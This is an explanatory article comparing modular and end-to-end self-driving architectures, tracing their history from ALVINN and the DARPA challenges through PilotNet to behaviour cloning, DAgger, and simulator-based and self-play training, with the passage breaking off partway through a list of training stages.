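# Modular pipelines and end-to-end learning in self-driving cars

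## What separates a modular driving system from an end-to-end one?

A self-driving car's software turns sensor data into steering, acceleration and braking many times a second, and engineers have built it in two broad ways. In a modular pipeline, they divide the work among separate parts and define in advance what each part passes to the others, such as a box around each car or the position of a lane edge. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole, from sensor data to a planned trajectory or the controls themselves, so training adjusts every layer of the network to reduce errors in the driving. Many current systems combine elements of both.

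For example, a car might be following a cyclist along a city street. A van is parked ahead of the cyclist, and someone in the driver's seat may open the door. If the door opens, or the cyclist even suspects it will, the cyclist will swing out into the space the car was about to use.

### The cyclist and the van in a modular pipeline

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical pipeline as a sequence of steps. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning. Localisation matches these data to a map to work out where the car is. Perception detects and classifies the objects around the car, in this case a cyclist and a stationary van, and gives each a position and a speed. Prediction forecasts where each will be over the next several seconds; here, the obvious forecast is that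 the cyclist will ride straight on and the van will stay put. Planning chooses the car's trajectory, perhaps overtaking with a metre of clearance. Control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

People can read the data these stages pass to each other. If the car drives too close to the cyclist, an engineer can check whether perception missed the cyclist, prediction was wrong or the planner left too little room, and then repair that one part. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) counts this as a major advantage of the modular design.

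The drawback is that each stage works only with what the previous one passes on. The camera image may show a head behind the van's side window, a dark line where its door is slightly ajar, or the cyclist glancing over one shoulder, but a box, a label and a speed include none of these details. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joining perception to prediction, modular interfaces often carry only selected quantities such as position, velocity, acceleration and distance. Tampuu and colleagues point out that later modules cannot recover what was left out. Their example is a hidden car at night that can be detected from its headlights reflecting off other objects. A planner that receives only object locations has no access to the reflection.

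Engineers can add a field for "door ajar", but they first have to think of it, then train the perception module to detect it and decide how the planner should respond. The right response also depends on the setting. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street the car should slow down because a child may follow the ball, while on a motorway braking hard may be more dangerous than hitting the ball.

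Research from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives some evidence of how much the discarded details matter. *MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) started from the observation that a pedestrian's pose and gaze are richer cues than a box. It gave a forecasting model the usual boxes, road layout and traffic signals, and added a few hundred compact numerical summaries of what the cameras and lidar had recorded about each element of the scene. On Waymo's public dataset, this improved one standard measure, the average distance between the best of several forecast paths and the path the road user took, by 10.3% in relative terms. A second measure, which also scores the model's confidence, improved by 6.6% in relative terms. The results show that boxes discard information useful for forecasting, but they are averages over all sorts of traffic and don't measure how much a turned head or a half-open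 door matters.

Information about uncertainty can also be lost between modules. Suppose the detector rates the cyclist as 45% likely to be on a bicycle and 55% likely to be on a motorcycle. A typical interface passes on only the most likely class, according to *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021), and the forecasting software usually treats its inputs as certain. The prediction module therefore receives "motorcycle" and forecasts that the rider will pull ahead. The planner times its move for a gap that will never appear, and the control module executes the plan. Tracking, which links detections from one moment to the next, can cause similar problems. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes identity switches, in which the software attaches one object's history to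 another and the prediction module extrapolates from that incorrect history.

*A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) attributes a fatal Tesla crash to a perception module that mistook a white trailer for sky, an error that then passed through the rest of the pipeline.

Developers can reduce such losses and still keep separate modules. Wang and colleagues report that forecasts improved when the forecasting module received the probability of every class instead of a single label. However, this change fixes only one loss, which someone had to notice first.

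### The same scene in a network trained as a whole

*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines end-to-end systems as "fully differentiable programs" that take in raw sensor data and produce a plan or low-level control commands. Differentiable means, roughly, that one can calculate how a slight change to any number inside the program affects the output, and training depends on that calculation.

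Suppose the training data include a recording of a human driver who came up behind such a cyclist and moved 1.4 metres to the side. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the network has only two adjustable numbers, called weights. An early layer multiplies a visual cue x, such as the dark line along the van's door, by a weight u to give a signal h. A later layer multiplies h by a weight v to give y, the distance in metres that the car moves over. If x = 1, u = 0.2 and v = 2, then h = 0.2 and y = 0.4, which is 1 metre less than the human driver moved. The squared error is (0.4 − 1.4)² = 1.

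The chain rule of calculus gives the rate at which this error changes with each weight:

- for the early weight u, 2 × (y − 1.4) × v × x = −4
- for the later weight v, 2 × (y − 1.4) × h = −0.4

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, u rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and v from 2 to 2.02, and the car now moves over by 0.81 metres. The early layer has become more sensitive to the line along the door, although nobody labelled that line as a door. A real network does the same with many more weights and examples, working backwards from the output layer by layer in a procedure called backpropagation.

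A conventional interface in the middle would output "door open" when h exceeds 0.5 and "door closed" otherwise. At h = 0.2 the output is "door closed", and a slightly larger u doesn't change it. The rate of change is zero, so the driving error stops at the interface and the early layer receives no correction. Wang and colleagues list such thresholds, the pruning of overlapping detections, and the hard assignment of detections to tracks among the operations that cut prediction off from the sensor data.

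In a modular pipeline, the perception module learns a separate task from driving, usually predicting boxes that people have drawn on recorded images. Tampuu and colleagues observe that this training gives all objects and locations equal weight, even though nearby moving objects matter most to driving. If the car passes too close to something, the perception module therefore stays the same until an engineer traces the fault to it and retrains it.

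An end-to-end network will not necessarily learn to respond to the door. The recordings must contain enough examples of drivers giving vans room, and the network may instead learn to respond to another cue that often appears with vans, such as a narrow street.

### The range between the extremes

Some designs fall between a pipeline with hand-written rules and a single undivided network. They differ in what information reaches the planner, the part that chooses the trajectory, and in how far back through the system driving errors are propagated during training.

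| Design | What the planner receives about the cyclist and van | What a driving error adjusts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written planning rules fed by learned perception | Boxes, labels, speeds, forecasts | Nothing, until engineers edit a rule or retrain a part |
| Separately trained learned modules | Much the same list | The planner alone |
| Structured end-to-end system | Learned features, often with readable objects and maps as well | Every layer |
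| Monolithic network | Learned features only, with no distinct planner | Every layer |

*Autonomy 2.0* (2021) described the top row as the industry's usual arrangement at the time, with machine learning for perception and prediction and rules for planning. *Autonomous Driving Stack Architecture*, the documentation for the open-source driving project Autoware, gives a working example of the row below. Autoware's Diffusion Planner is a neural network, but its inputs are the car's position, the map, the route, tracked objects and traffic-light states. A planner of this type can learn merging and giving way from human driving data, so engineers don't have to code those manoeuvres by hand, but its inputs still leave out the head behind the van's window.

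A structured end-to-end system keeps recognisable parts but trains them jointly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model of this kind, in which the training signal passes through every component. The components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. These can carry details that a bounding box would leave out. The model also outputs objects and road layout in readable form, so engineers can check whether it detected a cyclist, for example.

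A monolithic network has no readable intermediate outputs. According to Autoware, this design has no separate traffic-light or lane detection, and such information exists only implicitly in the network's internal features. This removes the human-made bottleneck but makes the system hard to debug and validate.

Any of the four can have a safety envelope, a separate check that rejects or replaces a trajectory that breaks explicit limits. The check does not change how developers trained the planner, so its presence is weak evidence of whether a system is end-to-end.

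### One word, several meanings

In this sense, "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained. Chen and colleagues say that the term does not necessarily mean one black box, and that an end-to-end system can have intermediate outputs like those of a classical pipeline. Other writers define the term differently. Tampuu and colleagues require only that a neural network make the main driving decisions, whatever its inputs and however many stages its training takes. Even a learned planner that takes bounding boxes as input could qualify under that definition.

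Companies tend to define "end-to-end" more narrowly, particularly when describing designs they reject. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) uses "pure end-to-end" only for a model that takes in raw pixels and directly outputs steering commands, and distinguishes Waymo's system from it. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) of General Motors likewise contrasts the company's design with end-to-end learning, even though corrections in that design flow from the trajectory back into a shared network. Both companies' learned models fit Chen and colleagues' definition of end-to-end.

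Tesla calls its driving system end-to-end. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI, said in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), that a single network takes in video and other sensor data and produces the car's next action, with no explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries along the way. Developers can still prompt the same network to output traffic lights or a 3D map of occupied space, which helps with debugging. The system is therefore close to monolithic, but not completely opaque. The London startup Wayve also sells its system as end-to-end, and that system produces a safety map of the traffic around it, according to Shirouzu's July 2026 report for Reuters.

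It is therefore more informative to ask whether driving errors are used to train a system's perception layers, and which human-readable outputs its network has to produce, than whether it is called modular or end-to-end.

### Training, testing and levels of automation

The two-weight example above was a case of behaviour cloning, which means training a network to output what a human driver did in the same situation. Given recorded situations s and human actions a, developers look for the weights θ that minimise the average of ℓ(π(s; θ), a), where π(s; θ) is the network's action and ℓ measures its distance from the human's.

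In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error instead of from human examples. It receives rewards (for progress, say) or penalties (for a collision), and training shifts it towards actions that earn higher rewards. Because the trials include mistakes, developers run most of them in simulation. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common recipe in which cloning produces a competent baseline and reinforcement learning then trains the system for rare and dangerous situations. Both methods can also train a learned planner inside a modular pipeline.

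Driving systems can be tested in open loop or closed loop. In open-loop testing, developers compare the system's outputs with a recording of a human driving. If the network proposes to squeeze past a cyclist and the human didn't, it gets a poor score, but the next frame still shows the car where the human put it. In closed-loop testing, the system's action changes what happens next. The simulated car squeezes past, the cyclist wobbles or brakes, and the system has to respond. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. Elluswamy warned in his talk that a network's open-loop results can look excellent even when it drives poorly.

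The levels of automation, from a scale published by the standards body SAE International, describe the human's duties. At Level 2 a human must supervise at all times, so if the van door opens and the software misses it, the driver is supposed to brake. At Level 4 the system drives without a human fallback within set conditions, such as a particular city, and would have to cope with the same mistake alone. Manufacturers also use the label "L2++", which Nebot and Berrio Perez apply to systems that do nearly all the driving in a city while a person watches. That person has the same duty as at Level 2. The architecture does not determine the level. Tesla, for example, has used its end-to-end software both in customers' supervised cars and in its robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas.

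## Why did engineered driving win the early decades?

Both designs were driving real vehicles by the end of the 1980s, but the engineered one pulled ahead over the next 20 years. The learned systems could follow a road and do little else. The contests that shaped the field required robots to keep to a set route, avoid obstacles and, by 2007, give way at junctions. The organisers also gave every team detailed route data, which suited software that engineers had written to work from a map.

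### ALVINN, a network that steered a van

In *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), Pomerleau (1989) described a neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its main input was a 30-by-32-pixel video image, taken from the blue part of the colour signal because the road stood out best there. A laser range finder added an 8-by-32 image of how near things were, and one further input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous frame. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs, for a total of about 36,600 connections.

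Forty-five of the outputs represented curves from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the curve whose unit was most active. The remaining output carried the road's brightness over to the next frame. Pomerleau trained the network to produce a "hill" of activity nine units wide instead of switching on a single correct unit. The target values were 1.00 at the correct curve, 0.89 on either side of it and 0.10 at the edges of the hill, so a near miss was penalized only slightly.

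The network was trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads because collecting enough real ones was laborious. After 40 training passes, it came within two units of the right curve on about 90% of new artificial pictures. On the Navlab, it followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Carnegie Mellon's conventional vision software had recently driven the same path about as accurately and twice as fast, though on a faster computer. But that software had taken many months to develop and tune, whereas the network needed half an hour of training once the road generator existed.

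A network trained on artificial pictures of gently curving roads became confused at a sharp bend. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver in about five minutes. This version used only the camera and had 5 hidden units and 30 outputs.

Learning from a person created a new difficulty, because someone who drives down the middle of the road never shows how to get back there. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the driver's steering to match. If the van appeared to be a metre too far right, the software paired the image with a command to steer further left. To prevent a long straight stretch from dominating the training examples, the software also kept a store of 200 scenes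 and replaced 15 at a time, removing the 10 that the network handled best and 5 at random.

Networks trained this way, one for each type of road, drove on a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), the van's top speed. An annotated bibliography, VisionBib's *15.3.25 CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*, records later runs at 55 mph on highways in light traffic. The Carnegie Mellon car that crossed the United States in 1995 ran RALPH, a different system from ALVINN.

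Pomerleau's reported half-mile runs ended at the end of the road or at a difficult intersection. At a fork, the 1989 network could produce two strong steering outputs at once, one for each branch, and the steering swung between them. The network had no route, so it had no basis for choosing a branch. It also depended little on detecting obstacles, since it drove no worse when Pomerleau replaced the laser image with a constant picture of an empty road.

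Engineered systems had limits too, but some were already much faster. Pomerleau cites Ernst Dickmanns's work in Germany. Dickmanns's software tracked lane markings and other features that programmers had chosen, and it drove at up to 60 mph on the autobahn. Pomerleau objected that it gained this speed by giving up generality, but that was a reasonable trade on a motorway.

### DAVE and the first desert race

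In 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a six-month project to find out whether a robot could learn everything between its sensors and its motors. The project produced DAVE, a model car 50 centimetres long with two cameras. Its convolutional network, which ran the same small filters over every part of the image, learned from recordings of a person steering by remote control. Tampuu and colleagues describe DAVE as the first end-to-end system to avoid obstacles.

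*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that DAVE could navigate a littered construction site for tens of metres. It also tended to steer towards the sun when the sun was low. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports that DAVE crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings, and acknowledges that it was too unreliable to replace modular systems. DARPA still thought the result good enough to start a four-year programme on learning for off-road robots.

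The agency's better-known project of 2004, the Grand Challenge, was a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles (229 km) of the Mojave desert. Fifteen robots started, and Thrun recalls in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* that the best covered 7.3 miles. As far as Bojarski, Chen and colleagues know, machine learning played little or no part in the race, so engineered driving did not begin with a success either.

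### How Stanley won in 2005

DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 over 132 miles, and five robots finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford University, won in just under seven hours. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues describe its software in *Stanley* (2006) as about 30 modules in six layers. Three layers did the driving in sequence, from sensor inputs to perception to control, and the other three handled start-up, communication with the vehicle and general services such as logging.

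The perception software divided the ground ahead into a grid and marked each cell as drivable, occupied or unknown. In its basic form, the rule marked a cell as occupied if two nearby laser points in it differed in height by more than a threshold. Ten times a second, the planner compared possible paths, each of which shifted the car sideways by some amount at some rate. It chose the one with the lowest cost, where hitting obstacles, leaving the permitted corridor and straying from the middle of the road all added to the cost. A controller then turned the front wheels to the angle

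δ = ψ + arctan(kx / u)

Here ψ is the angle between the car and the path, x is the car's sideways distance from the path, u is its speed and k is a constant. The car steers back harder the further it is from the path, and more gently at high speed. In an idealised model of the car, a small error provably shrinks exponentially. Stanley's engineers could write this correction as a single formula, whereas ALVINN had needed 14 altered copies of every image to learn to recover from drift.

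Learning was nevertheless important inside the modules. The laser map was the first example. An error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a wall, and on test data the basic rule for detecting obstacles marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles. The team replaced this rule with a probabilistic test tuned on human driving. They treated ground the driver had crossed as drivable and the strips on either side, roughly, as obstacles. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.002%.

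The camera software learned during the race. The lasers could detect obstacles out to about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team expected to need 35 mph. So Stanley learned the colours of the patch of road that the lasers had just found drivable, then looked for the same colours further ahead, often out to 70 metres. In a test, it adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second. The engineers didn't trust this method enough to steer by it, since drivable grass can be a different colour from the road, so they used it only to decide when to slow down. Even so, Thrun and colleagues estimate that without it Stanley would have taken about 11 minutes longer and might have lost to one of Carnegie Mellon's robots.

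A human driver also supplied the values of two settings, for how much jolting to tolerate and how quickly to speed up again after a bump. This was behaviour cloning on a very small scale. In each case, engineers decided beforehand what the learned part would output and what the rest of the software would do with it.

The separate parts also made faults easier to find. The team could replay recorded data through the software and run one subsystem alone. In December 2004 Stanley averaged about a mile between failures that required a human to step in. By July 2005 the figure was 20 miles, and the last 418 miles of testing before the qualifying event had none. The race still exposed a weakness of pipelines. The laser data stalled 17 times, for up to 1.1 seconds, which left some readings with the wrong time stamp. The mapping software relied on those time stamps, so it added phantom obstacles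 to the map. Stanley swerved around some of them, once onto the bank beside the road.

### Boss and the Urban Challenge

Stanley could not drive in traffic. When one robot caught up with another in the desert, officials paused the slower one so that the faster one only had to pass a stationary vehicle. In DARPA's next contest, the 2007 Urban Challenge, robots shared the streets of a disused military base with each other and with cars driven by professionals, and they had to obey California's driving rules.

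The winner was Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from a team that Carnegie Mellon led with General Motors and other companies. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, describe three layers of planning:

- The mission planner compared routes by expected time, counting the cost of a U-turn, for example.
- The behavioural layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at an intersection, and worked out what to do when the car got stuck.
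- The motion planner generated a fan of possible trajectories along the lane and scored each for closeness to obstacles, distance from the lane's centre and smoothness.

Perception gave these planners a list of moving vehicles, a map of fixed obstacles and the car's position relative to the road. Its forecasts were based on other vehicles keeping to their lanes, with several forecasts where a driver had a choice, such as at a junction. All of this depended on knowing where the lanes were. Boss's planners and tracker relied on explicit vehicle models, search procedures and heuristics, whereas much of Stanley's perception was tuned from data.

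### What the contest rules rewarded

Two hours before the 2005 race, DARPA gave each team a file listing 2,935 points along the route, with the permitted corridor width and speed limit at each. A robot that strayed well outside the corridor risked disqualification. Software that works in map coordinates can check directly whether the robot is inside the corridor. A network like ALVINN, which only outputs a steering direction, cannot, and it would also have needed a way to choose the right branch at every fork.

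Even with the file, the car still had to sense the road. On the narrowest mountain pass, Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre line, and Thrun and colleagues suspect that following the centre line would have been fatal in many places. But the remaining problem was mostly geometric, since the car had to find where the ground was flat and where something stuck up. Lasers measure this directly, while a camera system has to infer it.

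In 2007 the teams again received closely spaced route points, and they had access to high-precision satellite positioning. Boss's engineers had written software to estimate the shape of unmapped dirt roads, but switched it off for the final after examining the route points and aerial photographs of the course. They also preferred lidar and radar to cameras, partly because of the team's skills and partly because they thought direct measurements of distance and speed would matter more than richer images that were harder to interpret. A new rotating lidar from Velodyne gave many of the teams a 3D view, which Bojarski, Chen and colleagues call crucial for avoiding obstacles. The traffic rules also favoured explicit planning, because an engineer can write "the car that arrived first goes first" in a few lines of code, while a network would have needed many recorded examples of drivers taking turns.

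Learning's main advantage was quick adaptation to a new kind of road, which mattered less when all the robots drove one course that the organisers had described in advance. The victories are therefore good evidence for engineered driving on a mapped course with limited traffic, but weaker evidence about an ordinary city. They still had a lasting influence, because many of the leading researchers from the contests went on to run commercial self-driving projects.

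### PilotNet and the meaning of 98%

Two members of the DAVE team, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined the chip maker NVIDIA in 2015 to try the idea on public roads. Their system, first called DAVE-2 and later PilotNet, used far more computing power and data than DAVE. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues mounted three cameras behind a windscreen and had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016. The network had about 27 million connections but only about 250,000 adjustable parameters, because a convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image.

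PilotNet drove using only its centre camera. The two outer cameras supplied training images that, like ALVINN's shifted images, showed the road as it would look from a car too far left or right. The team used software to create further shifts and rotations, and paired each with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. An early network trained only on shifts drove a small test robot along a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off, and adding rotated images fixed the problem.

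The network output a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. This number is zero for driving straight, negative for left turns and positive for right turns. The network's early layers came to respond to the edges of the road, even though nobody had labelled them, because the edges helped to predict the steering.

To score the network in simulation, the team counted an intervention whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane's centre, and assumed that each would take a human six seconds:

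autonomy = (1 − 6 × number of interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100

Ten six-second interventions in 600 seconds give 90% autonomy. The well-known figure of 98% comes from the road. It is the team's reported share of time that the car steered itself on a typical drive from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands in New Jersey. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the distance as 20 km. If each takeover on the road also lasted six seconds, 98% would mean one every five minutes. At an average of 40 km/h, the trip would take half an hour and include six takeovers.

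The score also left out most of what makes city driving difficult. It excluded lane changes and turns from one road to another, and the training set contained only stretches where the driver stayed in lane. The car's ordinary adaptive cruise control handled its speed. A person had to take over at intersections because PilotNet had no route and could not begin a turn. The 98% therefore measures lane-keeping, not whether the system would stop at a red light or give way to a pedestrian. A slow drift on an empty road and a swerve towards a lorry also counted equally, as six seconds each.

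Good driving in one setting also did not always carry over to another. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team trained PilotNet on the demonstration course during a rainy spell. Its driving deteriorated when the sun came out, and the car failed to stay in its lane when the organisers changed the fences and banners. Retraining on the spot fixed both problems.

Early versions of PilotNet averaged about 10 km between takeovers on a New Jersey highway. By 2020 the best version averaged about 500 km on highways, not counting places where they split or merge. By then the designers had brought back some of the structure they had set out to avoid. The network learned from lane centres that people had marked by hand, and it output lane boundaries and several possible trajectories. A separate navigation system chose a trajectory, and a separate controller steered the car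 along it.

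## Why is copying human drivers not enough?

The artificial off-course images used to train ALVINN and PilotNet addressed a general weakness of behaviour cloning. A cloned network learns from the situations that human drivers get into, but when it drives, its own actions determine what the camera shows next. If it steers slightly too far right, the next image might show the road from 10 centimetres off the usual line. That view is a little less like the training images, so the next steering error is likely to be larger. A few seconds later the car may be heading for the kerb, and the recordings contain no example of how to get back.

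### How errors grow with the length of a drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Divide a drive into T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert in a situation that the expert would encounter. Then

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

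The bound grows with the square of T because a longer drive has more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more steps afterward that the mistake can affect. If ε is 0.0001 and T is 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.0001 = 1. Doubling T to 200 raises the bound to 4.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates this with an informal argument, which assumes that the network never recovers from its first mistake and incurs the full cost of 1 at every later step. About one in a hundred 100-step drives contains a mistake. On average, the mistake comes halfway through and affects about 50 steps, so the expected extra cost is about 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, within the bound of 1.

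Better training data can reduce this growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a network on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
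4. Add these answers to the data, retrain and repeat.

If the network now has error rate ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the earlier bound. (DAgger's full guarantee adds a term that doesn't grow with T, and requires enough rounds of training.)

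This advantage depends on the car being able to recover from a mistake. If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the two bounds are the same. The comparison also assumes an error rate of 0.0001 in both cases, although a network trained with DAgger must handle a wider range of situations.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A controller trained only on a person's laps did not improve when given more of them, because the person's laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

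Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can also achieve linear growth instead of squared growth if it is trained with the logarithmic loss. Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one network with shared weights handles every step, and that this network can match the expert exactly. Human drivers are less consistent, and Foster and colleagues found that squared growth is unavoidable in the worst case for inconsistent experts. They also accept that cloning is probably unstable in practice, and suggest that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

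### The car that stays stopped because it is stopped

A cloned network can also learn the wrong reason for a correct action, a fault known as causal confusion. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while the car records ten frames a second. The driver keeps the car stopped in the first 299 of the 300 frames and pulls away in the last. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can get 299 frames right with the rule "if stopped, stay stopped", without using the color of the light. When this network drives, it may never move again after it stops at a red light.

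Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, called this the inertia problem and measured it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They recorded 100 hours of driving by an expert program that had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian, and mostly trained on 10 of those hours. A trip was successful if the car reached its destination in time without a significant collision. In the training town, their best network succeeded on 97% of trips on empty streets and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, those rates fell to 90% and 24%.

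More data did not fix the problem. As the training set grew from 2 to 100 hours, a larger share of trips failed because the car stayed still, and most of the best results came from training on 10 hours. However, all of the data came from one simulated suburb with 2.9 km of road, so the result is little evidence of whether data from a large and varied fleet would help.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image as well as to drive. This pushed its early layers to pick up visual evidence about speed, such as free space and traffic lights, instead of relying on the speed reading. In the new town, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still failed to restart. Chance also had a large effect. Of two networks that differed only in the random numbers used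 in training, one crashed more often and the other kept stopping for no reason.

### ChauffeurNet and perturbed data

Waymo had met a similar problem with *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a learned planner that received a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights and surrounding vehicles from separate perception software. It was trained on about 60 days of continuous human driving. One of its inputs was the car's own recent path, and the researchers warned that a network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when that path showed the car already slowing down. The human driver had always started braking in the recordings, but nobody would do so when the network drove. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the past path in half of the training examples.

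Even with this change, plain cloning failed in difficult situations. They made three further changes:

- They shifted the car's position in some recorded trajectories by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to the original route.
- They added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. Human recordings contain no crashes, so the collision penalty would have had little effect without the altered trajectories, some of which ran into other vehicles.
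- In a random half of the examples, they ignored how closely the network matched the human and trained it only on these penalties and related objectives.

Each version of the planner drove through 20 variations of each situation in closed-loop simulation. When the car began off-centre on a bend, the plain clone never recovered and the final version always did. Faced with a parked car, the final version crashed 10% of the time and the others about half the time. The final version did worse behind a slow car, where it twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. Although the plain clone drove far worse than the final version, it matched recorded human trajectories more closely in open-loop tests.

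The final version also drove a real Waymo car, handling turns and stop signs. It could not make U-turns and sometimes got stuck, and its designers said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They expected it to improve next by practising rare situations in simulation.

### Training inside a simulator

With perturbed data, the network learns from mistakes that engineers have chosen. In a simulator, it can make its own mistakes, as in DAgger, without endangering anyone. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai, the company behind the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, did this with two simulators built from real driving video.

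The simpler simulator estimates the distance to everything in a frame and redraws the frame as it would look from a slightly different position. The other is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. This one generates the next video frame from earlier frames and the car's movement. Goff and colleagues trained it on 400,000 one-minute clips, about 6,700 hours of video.

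The simulated car also needs an expert to correct it. Goff and colleagues gave the world model a glimpse of where the human driver ended up several seconds later, and trained it to predict a path to that point from wherever the simulated car was. The driving network then learned to copy this path without seeing the future. They compared it with a network that had learned only from recordings, using a third simulator for the closed-loop tests:

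| Training | Settled into a good lane position | Completed lane changes | Open-loop trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Redrawn frames | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

As with ChauffeurNet, the worst driver had the lowest open-loop error.

The company then released both simulator-trained networks to 500 openpilot users for about two months. Users made 47,047 trips with the network trained on redrawn frames, which was switched on for 48% of the distance, and 40,026 trips with the one trained in the world model, which was switched on for 52%. This is good evidence that steering learned in a generated world works on real roads. The test did not measure safety, because drivers had to supervise throughout and could choose when to use the system. The networks controlled only the steering, while conventional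 adaptive cruise control handled speed, and the test did not include the network trained only on recordings.

### Reinforcement learning on rare events

The comma.ai network still copied an expert, although an artificial one. With reinforcement learning, developers instead score the results of the network's actions, so it may find a manoeuvre that nobody demonstrated. Some developers do this inside a world model. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a network that trained in 100,000 three-second episodes generated by the world model, about 83 hours in total, before further training in CARLA. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that, after similar training, a network had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios in closed-loop simulation than the carmaker's end-to-end baseline.

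*World Engine* (2026) combines cloning with practice on rare events. Its developers first clone human driving, then search the recordings for scenes where the clone would crash or leave the road. They rebuild these scenes in 3D and use a second learned model to vary the traffic, for example by making a neighbouring car cut in. Reinforcement learning then maximises

total reward − λ × (departure from the original clone)

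The reward covers safety, comfort and progress, and λ sets how strongly training keeps the network close to what it learned from people. On 288 difficult scenes from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, the share in which the car neither collided nor left the road rose from 73.7% to 88.9%.

The developers also applied the method to Huawei's production driving system, starting from a network trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 rare cut-in scenarios and by 15.8% in rare encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. On about 200 km of roads in Shanghai, the retrained network needed no takeovers and the original needed one. That difference could easily be luck, because a system that averages one takeover every 200 km would need none in more than a third of such tests.

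### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the same network drive many of the cars in a simulation, so the traffic changes as the network improves. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used this to train an end-to-end system without human trajectories to copy. The difficulty was cost, since reinforcement learning can need billions of steps and a large camera-based network is slow to run. They split the work into three stages:

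1. A small "teacher" network learned by reinforcement learning over 25 billion steps. It received the exact positions of lanes and road users instead of images. Each car had its own random weighting of rewards, which made some cautious and others aggressive.
2. A larger "student" network learned from simple rendered images in which vehicles are plain boxes. Copies of the student drove all the cars for 150 million steps, and the teacher supplied the correct trajectory wherever they ended up. This is DAgger with a network as the expert.
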